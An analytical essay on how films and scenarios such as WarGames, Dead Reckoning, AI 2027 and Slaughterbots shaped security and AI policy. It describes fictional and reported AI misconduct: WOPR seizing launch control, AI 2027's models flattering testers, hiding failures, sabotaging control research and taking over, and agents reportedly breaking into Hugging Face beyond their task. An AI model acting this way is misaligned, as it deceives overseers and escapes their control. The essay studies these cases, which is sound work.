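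Peter Schwartz, a forecaster at the Stanford Research Institute, helped turn the boy into a hacker. He told the writers about a new subculture of very bright youngsters absorbed in computers. The writers learned the rest from acquaintances, as Lasker recalled in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies*. A colleague of Parkes's explained that computers could connect over telephone lines, which is how the hero breaks in. David Scott Lewis, a member of a computer club at UCLA, described his own hacking. He used "war dialing", in which a computer calls one number after another until another computer answers.

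The writers doubted that this would work on the military, because they assumed it kept its computers off public telephone lines. Lasker lived a few blocks from RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the Pentagon, and its press office sent the pair to an engineer named Willis Ware. Ware had helped to design software for the real computer at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America. According to Fred Kaplan (2016), in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, Ware dismissed their doubts. He said the computer was supposed to be closed, but some officers liked to work from home at weekends and left a line open, so anyone who dialled the right number could get in.

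The writers therefore already had the idea of the break-in when they consulted Ware, who gave them the confidence to keep it and a reason why it could happen. The evidence for this is better than for most of the advice on *2001*, because Kaplan and Lasker give much the same account, although both gave it more than thirty years later.

The writers also had an adviser on nuclear command. Lasker pestered an Air Force press officer until he let the writers join a tour of NORAD's headquarters in Colorado, where its commander, General James Hartinger, invited them for a drink. They told him that the film would warn against taking people out of decisions about nuclear weapons. Hartinger loved the idea. He said that the Defense Department kept pressing him to do that for the sake of speed, that there had been false alarms, and that he slept well because he knew he was in charge. Each of the film's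 two main dangers, the intruder and the machine with too much authority, had the support of someone who knew the real system.

### Two dangers in one plot

*WarGames* opens with a drill that missile crews believe is a real order to launch. Many of them refuse to turn their keys, so officials replace the crews with a computer called WOPR, which has run simulated wars for years. David Lightman, a high school student, programs his computer to dial every number in a Californian town in search of a games company. He reaches WOPR instead, works out that the password is "Joshua", the name of the dead son of WOPR's designer, Stephen Falken, and chooses a game called Global Thermonuclear War.

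NORAD's screens fill with Soviet missiles that don't exist. David stops playing when he realises what he has done, but WOPR carries on, because its task is to win and it cannot tell a game from a war. The general in charge holds back from retaliating. WOPR then locks everyone out and starts working through the launch codes to fire the real missiles itself. David gets it to play noughts and crosses against itself, and every game ends in a draw. WOPR runs through all its war plans, finds no winner in any of them and stops, concluding that "the only winning move is not to play".

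WOPR is a misaligned AI. Its makers wanted a machine that would practise wars in simulation and launch missiles only on the president's order, but it was willing to use real warheads to win an exercise. It has no malice and shows no sign of consciousness, so it is closer to the HAL of Clarke's novel than to Skynet. The ending is less instructive. WOPR learns from a children's game, in about a minute, what its makers had failed to teach it, so a viewer could conclude that a dangerous machine will see sense if given time.

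### From Camp David to the directive

The film opened on 3 June 1983, and Reagan watched it at Camp David the next evening. Lasker had arranged the screening. His parents, an actress and a film producer, had often had the Reagans to dinner, and he rang Nancy Reagan's office with the offer after spotting her in a motorcade shortly before the release. Mark Weinberg, an assistant press secretary who was in the room, remembered a silence at the end until Nancy Reagan asked whether it could really happen. The president's doctor said that it could and that he had done it himself, referring to the scene in which David makes a free call from a payphone with the ring top of a drinks can.

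A few days later Reagan met members of Congress to talk about nuclear arms control, put down his cue cards and retold the plot. The reporter Lou Cannon described the scene in *The Reagan Presidency* (1991), long before Kaplan did. In Cannon's version Reagan said that he did not understand computers very well but that the young man in the film obviously did: "He had tied into NORAD!" Cannon puts the meeting two days after the screening, while Kaplan puts it on Wednesday 8 June.

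In Kaplan's account, Reagan then asked General John Vessey, the country's highest-ranking military officer, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey promised to find out and returned a week later to tell him, "Mr. President, the problem is much worse than you think."

Vessey's staff had passed the question to Donald Latham, the assistant secretary of defence in charge of communications. Latham had been an analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and he knew that it had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese systems. He reasoned that those countries could do the same to the United States. He was also an old friend of Ware's and had known about his concerns for years. Ware had therefore vouched for the film and also helped to convince the man who answered Reagan's question about whether it was realistic.

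According to Kaplan, the question set off a series of memos and studies that ended on 17 September 1984, when Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145). The directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), warned that foreign nations were extensively using technology to exploit electronic systems, and that terrorists and criminals could use it too. It made the secretary of defence responsible for protecting government systems and put the director of the NSA in day-to-day charge.

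Congress used the film as well. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984) records that a subcommittee watched a clip from *WarGames* during hearings on computer security in autumn 1983. The first witness was Neal Patrick, a 17-year-old member of a group of young hackers called the 414s. The group had got into a computer at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, with an unchanged default password from the manufacturer's manual. They then created an account called "Joshua" so that they could return.

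Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that committees working on the first federal laws against hacking had also watched clips of the film, and that it had been described in Congress as a realistic picture of the threat. Congress passed those laws as part of the Comprehensive Crime Control Act of 1984 and expanded them in 1986 into the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, still the main American law on hacking.

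### What officials knew before the film

The order of events fits the claim that the film led to the directive. It also shows how much had happened before June 1983.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 1967 | Ware describes how intruders could penetrate shared computers |
| November 1977 | President Carter's directive PD/NSC-24 sets a policy for protecting telecommunications |
| September 1982 | A House subcommittee holds a hearing on a computer crime bill |
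| 4 June 1983 | Reagan watches *WarGames* |
| 8 June 1983 | Reagan questions Vessey, on Kaplan's dating |
| 29 August 1983 | A working group starts to rewrite Carter's directive |
| 26 September 1983 | House hearings on computer security begin |
| 17 September 1984 | Reagan signs NSDD-145 |
| 12 October 1984 | The Comprehensive Crime Control Act becomes law |

Ware (1967) had given the warning in *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems*, at a computing conference in Atlantic City 16 years before Reagan saw the film. He described how a computer that many people use at once from distant terminals could leak secrets. An eavesdropper could tap the lines, a maintenance engineer could rewire the machine to ignore its own protections, and a clever user could alter the software to open a hidden way in. Ware wrote that deliberate attempts to penetrate military computers "must be anticipated". He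 also wondered whether a foreign government might one day have its professionals target a private network.

Kaplan presents this paper as a warning about the ARPANET, the Pentagon network that preceded the internet, but Ware doesn't mention the ARPANET in it. He wrote about the theft of information and did not discuss whether an intruder could set off a weapon or whether a computer should decide to use one.

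Kaplan also writes that Ware's warnings went unheeded for decades, but Ware (2000) recalled that his report "launched computer security within the DoD" (the Department of Defense). The report, *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, came from a Pentagon committee he chaired in the late 1960s, and it stayed classified for nine years before RAND republished it in 1979. By the time of the 1983 hearings, the department had a Computer Security Center that evaluated products and published criteria for them. Specialists had already listened to Ware, and the film brought the issue to their superiors.

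Congress was also considering computer crime legislation before the film opened. The House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act* (1984) is the transcript of a September 1982 hearing on a computer crime bill. In the autumn of 1983 legislators had real break-ins by the 414s to worry about as well as *WarGames*. *Attacks on computers*, a 1984 paper from Los Alamos, counted six computer crime bills in the House in 1983 and described the hearings as about the 414s and similar enthusiasts. *WarGames* gave members a shared picture of hacking, but it's hard to believe that without the film they would have ignored a break-in at a nuclear laboratory.

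### Would the directive have come without the film?

A CIA note dated 7 September 1983 gives a less dramatic account of the directive's origin. It accompanies an early draft, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983). According to the note, a member of the National Security Council's staff had convened a small group to rewrite Carter's 1977 directive, and the group had met on 29 August to discuss an NSA draft. The note does not mention the film, Reagan's question or Vessey. A short covering note might well omit them, but the officials involved evidently saw their work as revising an existing policy.

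The note gives some support to the idea that the film influenced the directive, because it identifies the addition of computers as the change that significantly altered the directive's scope. Carter's directive had dealt with telephone and radio links, and according to a CIA comparison of the two texts, it "did not specifically address" automated information systems. The new subject was therefore the one Reagan had asked about, and it appeared in a draft about eleven weeks after Vessey answered him.

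The NSA had its own reasons to add computers to the directive, since doing so greatly enlarged its power. The CIA's *Comparison of Proposed NSDD with PD-24* complained that the draft would put a military agency in charge of security for every automated system in the government, including word processors. According to Kaplan, Latham drafted the directive and gave this role to the NSA because he thought no other agency could do the job. Reagan's question may have let Latham and the NSA push through something they already wanted.

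The government would probably have revised Carter's directive eventually even if Reagan had not seen WarGames. Telephones and computers were merging, the NSA wanted a larger role, and the 414s were about to make weak passwords a national story. The film most plausibly sped up the revision, and it may have helped extend it to computers. A memo connecting Reagan's question to the August working group would make the case much stronger, but Kaplan's article, which draws on interviews and documents from the Reagan Library, does not quote one.

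The claim has also grown as people have repeated it. Parkes learned that his film had affected policy only when Kaplan interviewed him, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Screenwriter Walter Parkes on how fiction can inspire change*. In New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018), Bankston called the case one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy. SlashFilm's *Why Ronald Reagan Was Terrified Of A Beloved '80s Movie* changes the location of the screening to the White House and presents the directive as Reagan's response to the film's threat to the missile arsenal, which the directive does not address.

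### Which danger reached policy

Reagan seems to have taken both dangers in the film seriously. His remark about NORAD and his question to Vessey, as Kaplan reports them, were about the break-in. Weinberg, writing in The Washington Times (2018), remembered that the possibility of launching a nuclear war by accident stayed with Reagan, and said the film reinforced a fear he already had. Weinberg linked this fear to Reagan's support for the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned missile shield, but Reagan had announced that plan in March 1983, before he saw *WarGames*.

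Of the dangers in WarGames, NSDD-145 addresses only the break-in. The released text does not contain the words "nuclear", "missile" or "weapon", and it does not cover which decisions a computer may make or when a person must approve them. It defines security as protection against "interception, unauthorized electronic access, or related technical intelligence threats". By that definition, WOPR would have no security problem at the most dangerous point in the film, when David is in the control room trying to help and the threat comes from the machine continuing its task.

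The government withheld one passage of the directive, just before paragraph 13. The passage is unlikely to be about launch decisions, because the corresponding paragraph in an earlier White House draft deals with foreign purchases of property that could help spies listen in on American communications.

Hartinger supported the film's other message, so it did not fail to reach policy for lack of expert backing. Two other explanations seem more likely. Hartinger had told the writers that people were still in charge of the missiles, so an official asked about WOPR could truthfully have replied that the military had no such machine. The break-in, by contrast, was already possible, and an agency that specialised in break-ins wanted the job of preventing them.

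Even so, the danger of trusting computers too far was real. Rogoway (2019) points out in *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously* that on 3 June 1980, exactly three years before *WarGames* opened, a faulty 46-cent part made American warning systems report a huge Soviet missile attack. Officers recognised the false alarm in time. At the 1983 hearings, the computer crime expert Donn Parker listed an airliner crash that had killed 257 people, which he blamed on negligent programming of a navigation computer. The subcommittee classed it as computer crime, alongside bank fraud. Lewis later told MEL Magazine that after Reagan saw the film, the military put more people in the loop and took its systems offline, but the directive contains no such measures.

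Even on intrusion, the film showed only part of the problem. It was right about open telephone lines and careless passwords, as the 414s had shown. But the House Committee on Science and Technology found that the greatest threat still came from people with permission to use the computers, although the media kept concentrating on hackers. Ware testified that this was particularly true in business, where insiders committed most known computer crimes. A dishonest payroll clerk would have been a more typical offender than David Lightman, who is an outsider.

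The directive's results were also quite different from the film's plot. The NSA's internal journal, *Cryptolog*, reported that the agency had to provide secure communications, including telephones, for as many as 500,000 users. Representative Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, objected to giving an intelligence agency power over civilian computers, and Congress passed a law that took much of that power away.

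### How a warning travels through a film

Kirby calls the process the "WarGames Effect". In his interview with MEL Magazine, he compared it to the Ghost of Christmas Future in *A Christmas Carol*, who shows Scrooge a terrible future that he can still prevent. Ware differs somewhat from Kirby's disaster-film consultants, who hoped to raise an alarm. The writers approached Ware, and he seems only to have answered their questions honestly.

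The *WarGames* case suggests that a film mainly changes who is paying attention. Ware had convinced the specialists years earlier, including some in senior posts, but their concern had not reached the president. The film brought it to his attention in one evening, and his question then went to the specialists, who confirmed the danger and had a policy to offer. Journalists have described stories reaching President Biden and Vice President Vance in a similar way.

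The process depended on a lot of luck. Lasker knew the Reagans, Reagan liked to talk about films, and his question had a clear answer that Latham could give within a week. If Reagan had asked whether a computer might one day misunderstand its task and start a war, Vessey would have had far fewer people to consult. Reagan spent 183 weekends at Camp David and usually watched two films on each, by Cannon's count. Weinberg, who watched hundreds of them with him, knew of only one that had affected Reagan's thinking as president.

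## Case reports: Mission: Impossible, AI 2027 and the White House

In 2023 Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, a film about a dangerous AI, at Camp David. Reporters connected the viewing with the executive order on AI that he signed on 30 October 2023, just as they had connected a policy with Reagan's viewing of *WarGames* there forty years earlier. In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance said that he had read *AI 2027*, whose authors include professional AI forecasters.

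### Biden and the Entity

The villain of *Dead Reckoning* is the Entity, an AI that began as a cyberweapon and escaped its makers' control. In the opening minutes it tricks the crew of a Russian submarine into firing at an enemy that isn't there, and their own torpedo comes back and kills them. Governments then compete to capture the Entity for their own use, while Tom Cruise's character wants to destroy it.

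Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff, watched the film with Biden. Boak and O'Brien (2023) quoted him in the Associated Press article *Biden signing new AI order*: "If he hadn't already been concerned about what could go wrong with AI before ..." Reed assumed that Biden was already concerned, and he did not connect the film with the order.

Two days later Fortune ran an article about the film headlined *The White House just revealed a key factor driving Biden's new order*. Hagy and Jones (2023) wrote that the film had "helped inspire" Biden to sign, but their only evidence was Reed's remark. They also reported that the order had taken months to prepare, that Biden was already alarmed about AI before he saw the film, and that it was unclear when he had watched it.

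| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The White House publishes its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* |
| May 2023 | The heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google discuss the risks of AI with officials in Washington |
| June 2023 | Biden discusses AI with campaigners in San Francisco |
| 12 July 2023 | *Dead Reckoning* opens in American cinemas |
| 21 July 2023 | Biden announces voluntary safety commitments by AI companies |
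| 26 October 2023 | Biden and his aides go through the final order |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs the order |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes the order |

Biden's science advisers discussed AI at two meetings and his cabinet at two more. Reed said real examples of AI had also alarmed Biden, who had seen fake images of himself and his dog and heard software imitate a voice after listening to it for three seconds. Boak and O'Brien reported that the prospect of fake images and sounds led Biden to make the labelling of AI-generated content a priority. The film may have reinforced this worry, since the Entity imitates a colleague's voice to send Cruise's character the wrong way.

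The order's strongest safety measure required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write standards for testing models before release, and the Commerce Department was to produce guidance on labelling AI-generated content.

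The order does resemble the film in that its definition of the models that needed watching included any that could escape human control through deception, as the Entity does. But Biden's staff could have got this idea without the film. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, had signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

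Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. The Commerce Department kept the AI Safety Institute, which it had set up to test models, but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

No AI adviser to *Dead Reckoning* has been identified, but the film still worried President Biden, much as *WarGames*, which had several expert advisers, had worried Reagan. Expert advice is therefore not needed to get a president's attention, though it may matter more for what happens next. Reagan asked whether the break-in in *WarGames* was possible, and officials could confirm that it was because Willis Ware had told the writers the truth. Nobody has reported Biden asking a question about the Entity, the AI in *Dead Reckoning*, and his experts had already been briefing him for months.

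### How forecasters wrote *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, worked on forecasting at OpenAI until 2024, when he resigned partly because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly. In 2021 he had written a shorter scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in which he predicted the spread of chatbots and American limits on chip exports, though he got some of the dates wrong. After leaving OpenAI, he founded the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit, to write a sequel.

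His co-authors were Eli Lifland, a prize-winning forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who had worked on AI policy in Washington; Romeo Dean, a Harvard student who specialised in computer hardware; and the blogger Scott Alexander. Lifland told Filan (2026), in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that he wrote the first version in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. It took more than another year to produce the published text.

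The AI Futures Project team wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, deciding what would most plausibly happen next. When they reached the end, they threw the story away and started again. According to its introduction, *AI 2027* drew on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, which were war games about the arrival of very powerful AI. In one exercise, players had their AIs invent a reliable lie detector, which Kokotajlo had not thought of. Leaders could use it to check whether a rival government was keeping to a treaty, but the president also used it to test officials' loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup.

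Alexander joined late and rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. The authors joke on the website that "the fun parts of the story are his" and the boring parts theirs. In Hollywood, writers usually invent the plot and scientists correct it, but experts wrote *AI 2027* themselves, so their views certainly reached the script. They did give up some control over emphasis, and critics have since blamed Alexander's rewriting for what some readers took from the story.

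### Two endings

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses each version of its AI to help build the next. Early in 2027 China steals a copy of one version, which shrinks the American lead to a few months. By the autumn the AIs do almost all the research, and the company's staff find signs that the latest version, Agent-4, has been sabotaging research meant to keep AI under control. An employee leaks the evidence to *The New York Times*. A committee of officials and company executives then votes on whether to slow down.

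In the "race" ending they carry on. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's own goals, and the government and the company come to depend on Agent-5 for nearly everything. Robots build factories that build more robots. The United States and China make peace by agreeing to a jointly designed AI, without realising that both countries' systems are misaligned and have made a bargain with each other. In 2030 the AI releases a biological weapon. Drones kill most of the survivors, and robots scan the brains of the dead.

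In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes for caution and OpenBrain switches to a safer way of building AI, which works, although the company has only a few months to check. American AI ends up obeying its makers while China's does not, and the two countries again reach a deal. The outcome is better, but a small group of executives and officials holds most of the power. Lifland admitted to Filan that people in this ending get luckier than they should. The team had tried to write a version in which a longer slowdown made success more certain, but could not find political events that seemed realistic enough.

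The authors considered the race ending more likely, but included the slowdown ending partly to avoid seeming more certain of doom than they were. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published as one author's own view, went further. It treated the race ending as the only realistic path and described the slowdown as "an exercise in hope". The agreement is not surprising, since the institute has long warned about misaligned AI and Larsen used to work there.

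### How the misaligned system behaves

The AI in *AI 2027* becomes dangerous gradually. OpenBrain writes rules and principles for its AI and trains it to follow them, but cannot look inside the system to see whether the training has worked. Agent-1 flatters the researchers, and in staged tests it hides evidence that it has failed at a task, because this earns better ratings. Later versions develop goals that their makers never intended, and pursue them more and more consistently.

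Agent-4's goals are less dramatic than those film villains usually have. Knowledge, resources and survival are useful to a system with almost any aim, and researchers call these instrumentally convergent goals. In the story, training leads Agent-4 to pursue them for their own sake, and it doesn't need to hate people or become conscious to do so. Lifland put the chance of this outcome at perhaps 10 or 20 percent. The team chose it because the story needed its AI to have specific goals, though nobody could predict them with confidence.

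Lifland puts the point of no return at the end of 2027, but the AI attacks only in 2030, when its robots can keep power stations and chip factories running without human help. It behaves well until then because rebelling earlier would only add risk. The writers were unsure about the massacre, and Lifland thought the chance that a misaligned AI in control would kill everyone was below half, since keeping people alive would take very little of its resources.

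### Forecast or fiction

Kokotajlo distinguishes forecasts from fiction by the author's aim. In jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction*, a podcast interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun, he said people usually write fiction to entertain or to prove a point, which makes it "dangerous to learn from". His team was trying to guess what would actually happen, and he hoped the result was a better guide than "the movies you see in Hollywood".

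Many readers called it fiction anyway, though not always as an insult. The day after publication, a column in The Star, *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), described it as rigorously researched science fiction. Inference Magazine's review, *AI 2027*, recommended reading it both as a forecast and as speculative fiction meant to win converts. The reviewer expected AI to automate much research but thought the authors had worked backwards from a dramatic ending. He was especially unconvinced by the arms race, in which American leaders are jubilant at the prospect of a decisive victory. He thought real governments fear anything that upsets the nuclear balance, including their own success.

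Other critics objected to the form of AI 2027. Sun summarised an argument by Jessica Dai and Saffron Huang that AI 2027 used its authors' credentials to make doom seem inevitable and hid how much people could still change. The blogger titotal found errors in the model behind the dates and thought the exercise gave a false sense of certainty. Lifland accepted some of the corrections and adjusted the model, but maintained that such scenarios were worth writing.

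Critics of such scenarios have a strong case that every added detail makes a story less likely to come true. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has about an 11 percent chance. Yet Lifland told Filan that danger feels more real to readers in a scenario than in an abstract argument, so the same details make *AI 2027* both more persuasive and less likely to come true. Kokotajlo agreed that the chance of events unfolding exactly as written was extremely small. He hoped that people would write many competing scenarios, but a contest for them drew only about 15 entries, most of them poor.

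The title of *AI 2027* shows how a story can constrain a forecast. By publication, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the takeoff of AI research had moved from 2027 to 2028, and most of his colleagues' estimates were later still. Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that they kept the date because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because "it would be annoying to change". He suggested treating the scenario as faster than about 80 percent of the possibilities. In November 2025 the team added a note to the website to correct the impression that they knew the date.

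Kokotajlo's distinction still has some value. A film-maker who learns that a plot is impossible can keep it for dramatic effect, as Kubrick kept the lip-reading. The *AI 2027* team published its reasoning and numbers, so readers could check them and later see which were wrong. Someone who reads only the story will find this difference much harder to see.

### What Vance took from it

About a million people visited the AI 2027 website in its first few weeks, according to Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. Vance was the most powerful known reader of AI 2027. He mentioned it to Ross Douthat, a *New York Times* columnist who had interviewed Kokotajlo a little earlier. AI was not the main subject of Vance's conversation with Douthat. The summary in RealClearReligion's *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (21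 May 2025) covers only deportations, tariffs and Vance's religion.

Vance told Douthat that he hadn't listened to the earlier episode but that "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on". Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, adding that he did not mean "the ultimate Skynet scenario". Vance said he didn't know. If America paused, he asked, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" Americans might then, he said, find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

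This is close to the question the committee votes on in *AI 2027*, and people who had read both disagreed about what Vance's answer meant. Some saw it as a failure of the scenario, arguing that most of the text is a thriller about a race with China and that Alexander's lively rewriting had obscured the warning about misalignment. China's AI is misaligned in both endings and only America's can turn out well, so a reader could easily conclude that safety and American victory are the same thing. Defenders replied that Washington had worried about Chinese technology for over a decade before *AI 2027*, and thought it remarkable that a vice president had not dismissed a pause outright.

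The defenders are right that AI 2027 did not cause Vance's concern about China. In a speech in Paris in February 2025, two months before the scenario was published, he said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned other countries against working with authoritarian governments on AI.

His answer to Douthat suggests, however, that he did not take in the part about misalignment. Vance feared an AI that would serve China and enslave Americans, which is a danger of misuse by a foreign power. In *AI 2027*, China's AI deceives the Chinese government just as Agent-5 deceives the American one, and in the race ending everyone dies whichever country is ahead. Vance could have said everything he told Douthat without reading the scenario. But a few spoken sentences are thin evidence of what someone understood, and he may have thought the distinction between misuse and misalignment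 too fine for an interview.

In AI 2027, Vance wins the 2028 presidential election. Kokotajlo told Sun that this was only the authors' best guess and that they had no confidence he would even run. Vance's role in the story gave him an unusual reason to be curious about it, and may partly explain how it reached him.

Kokotajlo had worried about this kind of reading. He expected AI companies to cite *AI 2027* when raising money and to justify cutting corners on safety by saying "But China!" He told Sun that the thought kept him up at night a bit. He argued that the companies would otherwise find another excuse, and that it would be silly to keep quiet about a cliff because the bus driver might accelerate.

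### What the authors have changed

The authors have since moved their forecasts both later and earlier. Kokotajlo's median for an AI as good as the best experts at nearly all mental work went from 2028 at publication to about 2030. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for the full automation of coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The team also graded its own scenario against events. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put AI progress at about 70 to 90 percent of the speed in the story. It judged the section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", very accurate and the one on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", mostly a miss. In that section, China's leader merges the country's AI research into one national project and devotes most new chips to it. The team had seen no sign of this, although its guess that Chinese models would be about six months behind the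 best American ones held up fairly well. The theft of the American model, which the story sets in 2027, was not yet due. The team thought its biggest error was about how prominent AI would become in public opinion. But the rivalry with China, which came up in Vance's answer, has so far not intensified as it does in the story.

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a follow-up from the same group, drops the assumption that one American company is far ahead and gives OpenBrain two close rivals. It also reconsiders whether a company could simply shut down a misaligned system as capable as Agent-4.

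In July 2026 the group published *AI 2040*, a scenario it called "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence, an AI far better than people at everything, from 2030 to 2040. China pauses too, which answers Vance's question about a pause. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an introduction to an interview about the scenario, describes a deal that each side can verify. By Kokotajlo's definition, *AI 2040* is closer to fiction than *AI 2027*, because the group wrote it to make a point.

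### Films and scenarios in Congress

Legislators have used films to introduce the subject of AI danger. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, began a hearing in June 2025 by playing a clip from *The Matrix*. He warned of a "rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control," as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described in *Congress Asks Better Questions*. The clip put loss of control on the agenda of a committee focused on China, which seems hard to do, judging by the argument over *AI 2027*. But it gave members no information about how an AI might break loose, and a science fiction film is not evidence that one would.

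By the summer of 2026, legislators had real incidents to cite. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Representative Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) begins its case for an emergency off-switch with that break-in and similar incidents at Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes a letter to OpenAI in which Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, cited the company's own investigation and three Anthropic researchers' estimate that AI had a more than 10 percent chance of killing everyone within a decade.

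Hawley's subcommittee invited Kokotajlo to testify on 30 September 2026. In his opening statement, published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he based his argument on the Hugging Face break-in and did not mention *AI 2027*. He said that the agents had known they were going beyond their task, and that more capable ones might do the same without anyone noticing. He asked for more openness from the companies and for less computing power to go into automating AI research.

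Kokotajlo did use a film to explain to the senators why a narrow investigation was not enough. OpenAI had let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigate only one incident and had given it six days on the premises. He compared this to being invited to Jurassic Park to look into one worker's death while the owners refused to discuss the other dinosaurs that had escaped. The film's scientific accuracy was irrelevant, because the senators needed to remember only that the park's owners had reasons to hide its problems.

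Hawley called for companies to pay for damage done by their agents, which put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Even after the break-in, senators split over whether slowing down would hand China the lead, the objection Vance had raised sixteen months earlier, Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*.

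## Observation of a campaign: Slaughterbots and the effort to ban autonomous weapons

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons had to contend with *The Terminator* before they launched their campaign, and in 2017 some of their allies made a film, *Slaughterbots*. Throughout the campaign, governments were discussing such weapons at the United Nations (UN) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts landmines and bans blinding lasers. A political scientist attended part of the campaign, so some of the evidence comes from direct observation rather than, as with *WarGames*, from memories recorded decades later.

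### Who used *The Terminator*

Charli Carpenter of the University of Massachusetts thought that scholars often linked popular culture to world politics but seldom investigated the connection directly. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Carpenter conducted in-depth interviews with leading campaigners and observed campaign events as a participant. Carpenter's earlier article in Good Authority, *The SkyNet factor* (2014), describes a UN meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva in May 2014, where seventeen lawyers, roboticists and ethicists addressed delegates from 87 countries. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, lobbied from the sidelines.

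Journalists immediately drew on films. The Wall Street Journal ran its report under the headline "It's Judgment Day for Killer Robots at the UN" with a still from *RoboCop*, and Reuters used a picture from *The Terminator*. But no campaigner mentioned either film in the debate itself. The speakers who brought up science fiction were defending the weapons. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist, accused the coalition of relying on "pathos" and "hype". Nils Melzer, of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, began with an image from *Terminator 2* and promised an "objective" view that would not demonise the technology.

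The comparison therefore helped the campaign's opponents most, because it let them answer a legal argument as if it were a film plot. The roboticist Noel Sharkey had made that argument in 2008, when he told reporters that he saw no way for a robot to tell soldiers from civilians, as the laws of war require.

*The Terminator* may also have delayed the campaign. When Sharkey and other scientists asked disarmament groups for help, the groups refused, partly because they feared people would dismiss the issue as science fiction. The groups did not launch their campaign until April 2013, six years after scientists first raised the alarm.

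The campaigners chose the name "killer robots" deliberately. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of earlier disarmament campaigns, thought it best to mention science fiction at the start and then move on to real weapons. The campaign's mascot was a friendly robot named David Wreckham. In papers for governments, the campaigners used the terms "fully autonomous weapons" and "meaningful human control". Mary Wareham, the coordinator, said their first press release had made clear that they were not talking about the Terminator.

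The campaigners were less strict than this suggests. Carpenter blames newspaper editors for the science fiction headlines on campaigners' articles, but in February 2014 the campaign's own website carried a piece by Wareham titled "Robocop Hits the Right Messages". Human Rights Watch, which led the coalition, published Wareham's "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots" that May, shortly before the Geneva meeting. The campaigners evidently used films to attract the public but avoided them in front of diplomats.

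Carpenter's account is most reliable on what people said in the meeting, which anyone present could check. It is less reliable on motives, because campaigners had good reason to present themselves to an interviewer as sober. Carpenter also found in a survey that having seen *The Terminator* made no significant difference to Americans' views of the weapons. The film may have influenced how officials and journalists talked about the weapons more than what the public thought of them.

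### How Russell came to make *Slaughterbots*

Stuart Russell told Crowder (2017), in an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that he had met one of those officials, a very senior figure at the US Defense Department. The official said "with a straight face" that he had consulted his experts and that autonomous weapons were not going to take over the world like Skynet, which was not what Russell had come to discuss. Russell decided that if someone so senior misunderstood the danger, almost everyone did, and that a film would make the danger clear.

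Russell was worried about the scale of possible attacks. An attack by ten thousand remotely piloted drones needs ten thousand pilots, but if the drones choose their own targets, one person can launch them all. He compared this to Google, which serves a billion customers without a billion employees because its software repeats the same step as often as necessary.

The Future of Life Institute paid for the film. Russell wrote a one-page outline, and a production company turned it into a script. He said that little of his outline survived and that the company came up with the opening scene. Even here, where an AI researcher started the project, professional film-makers invented most of what the audience sees.

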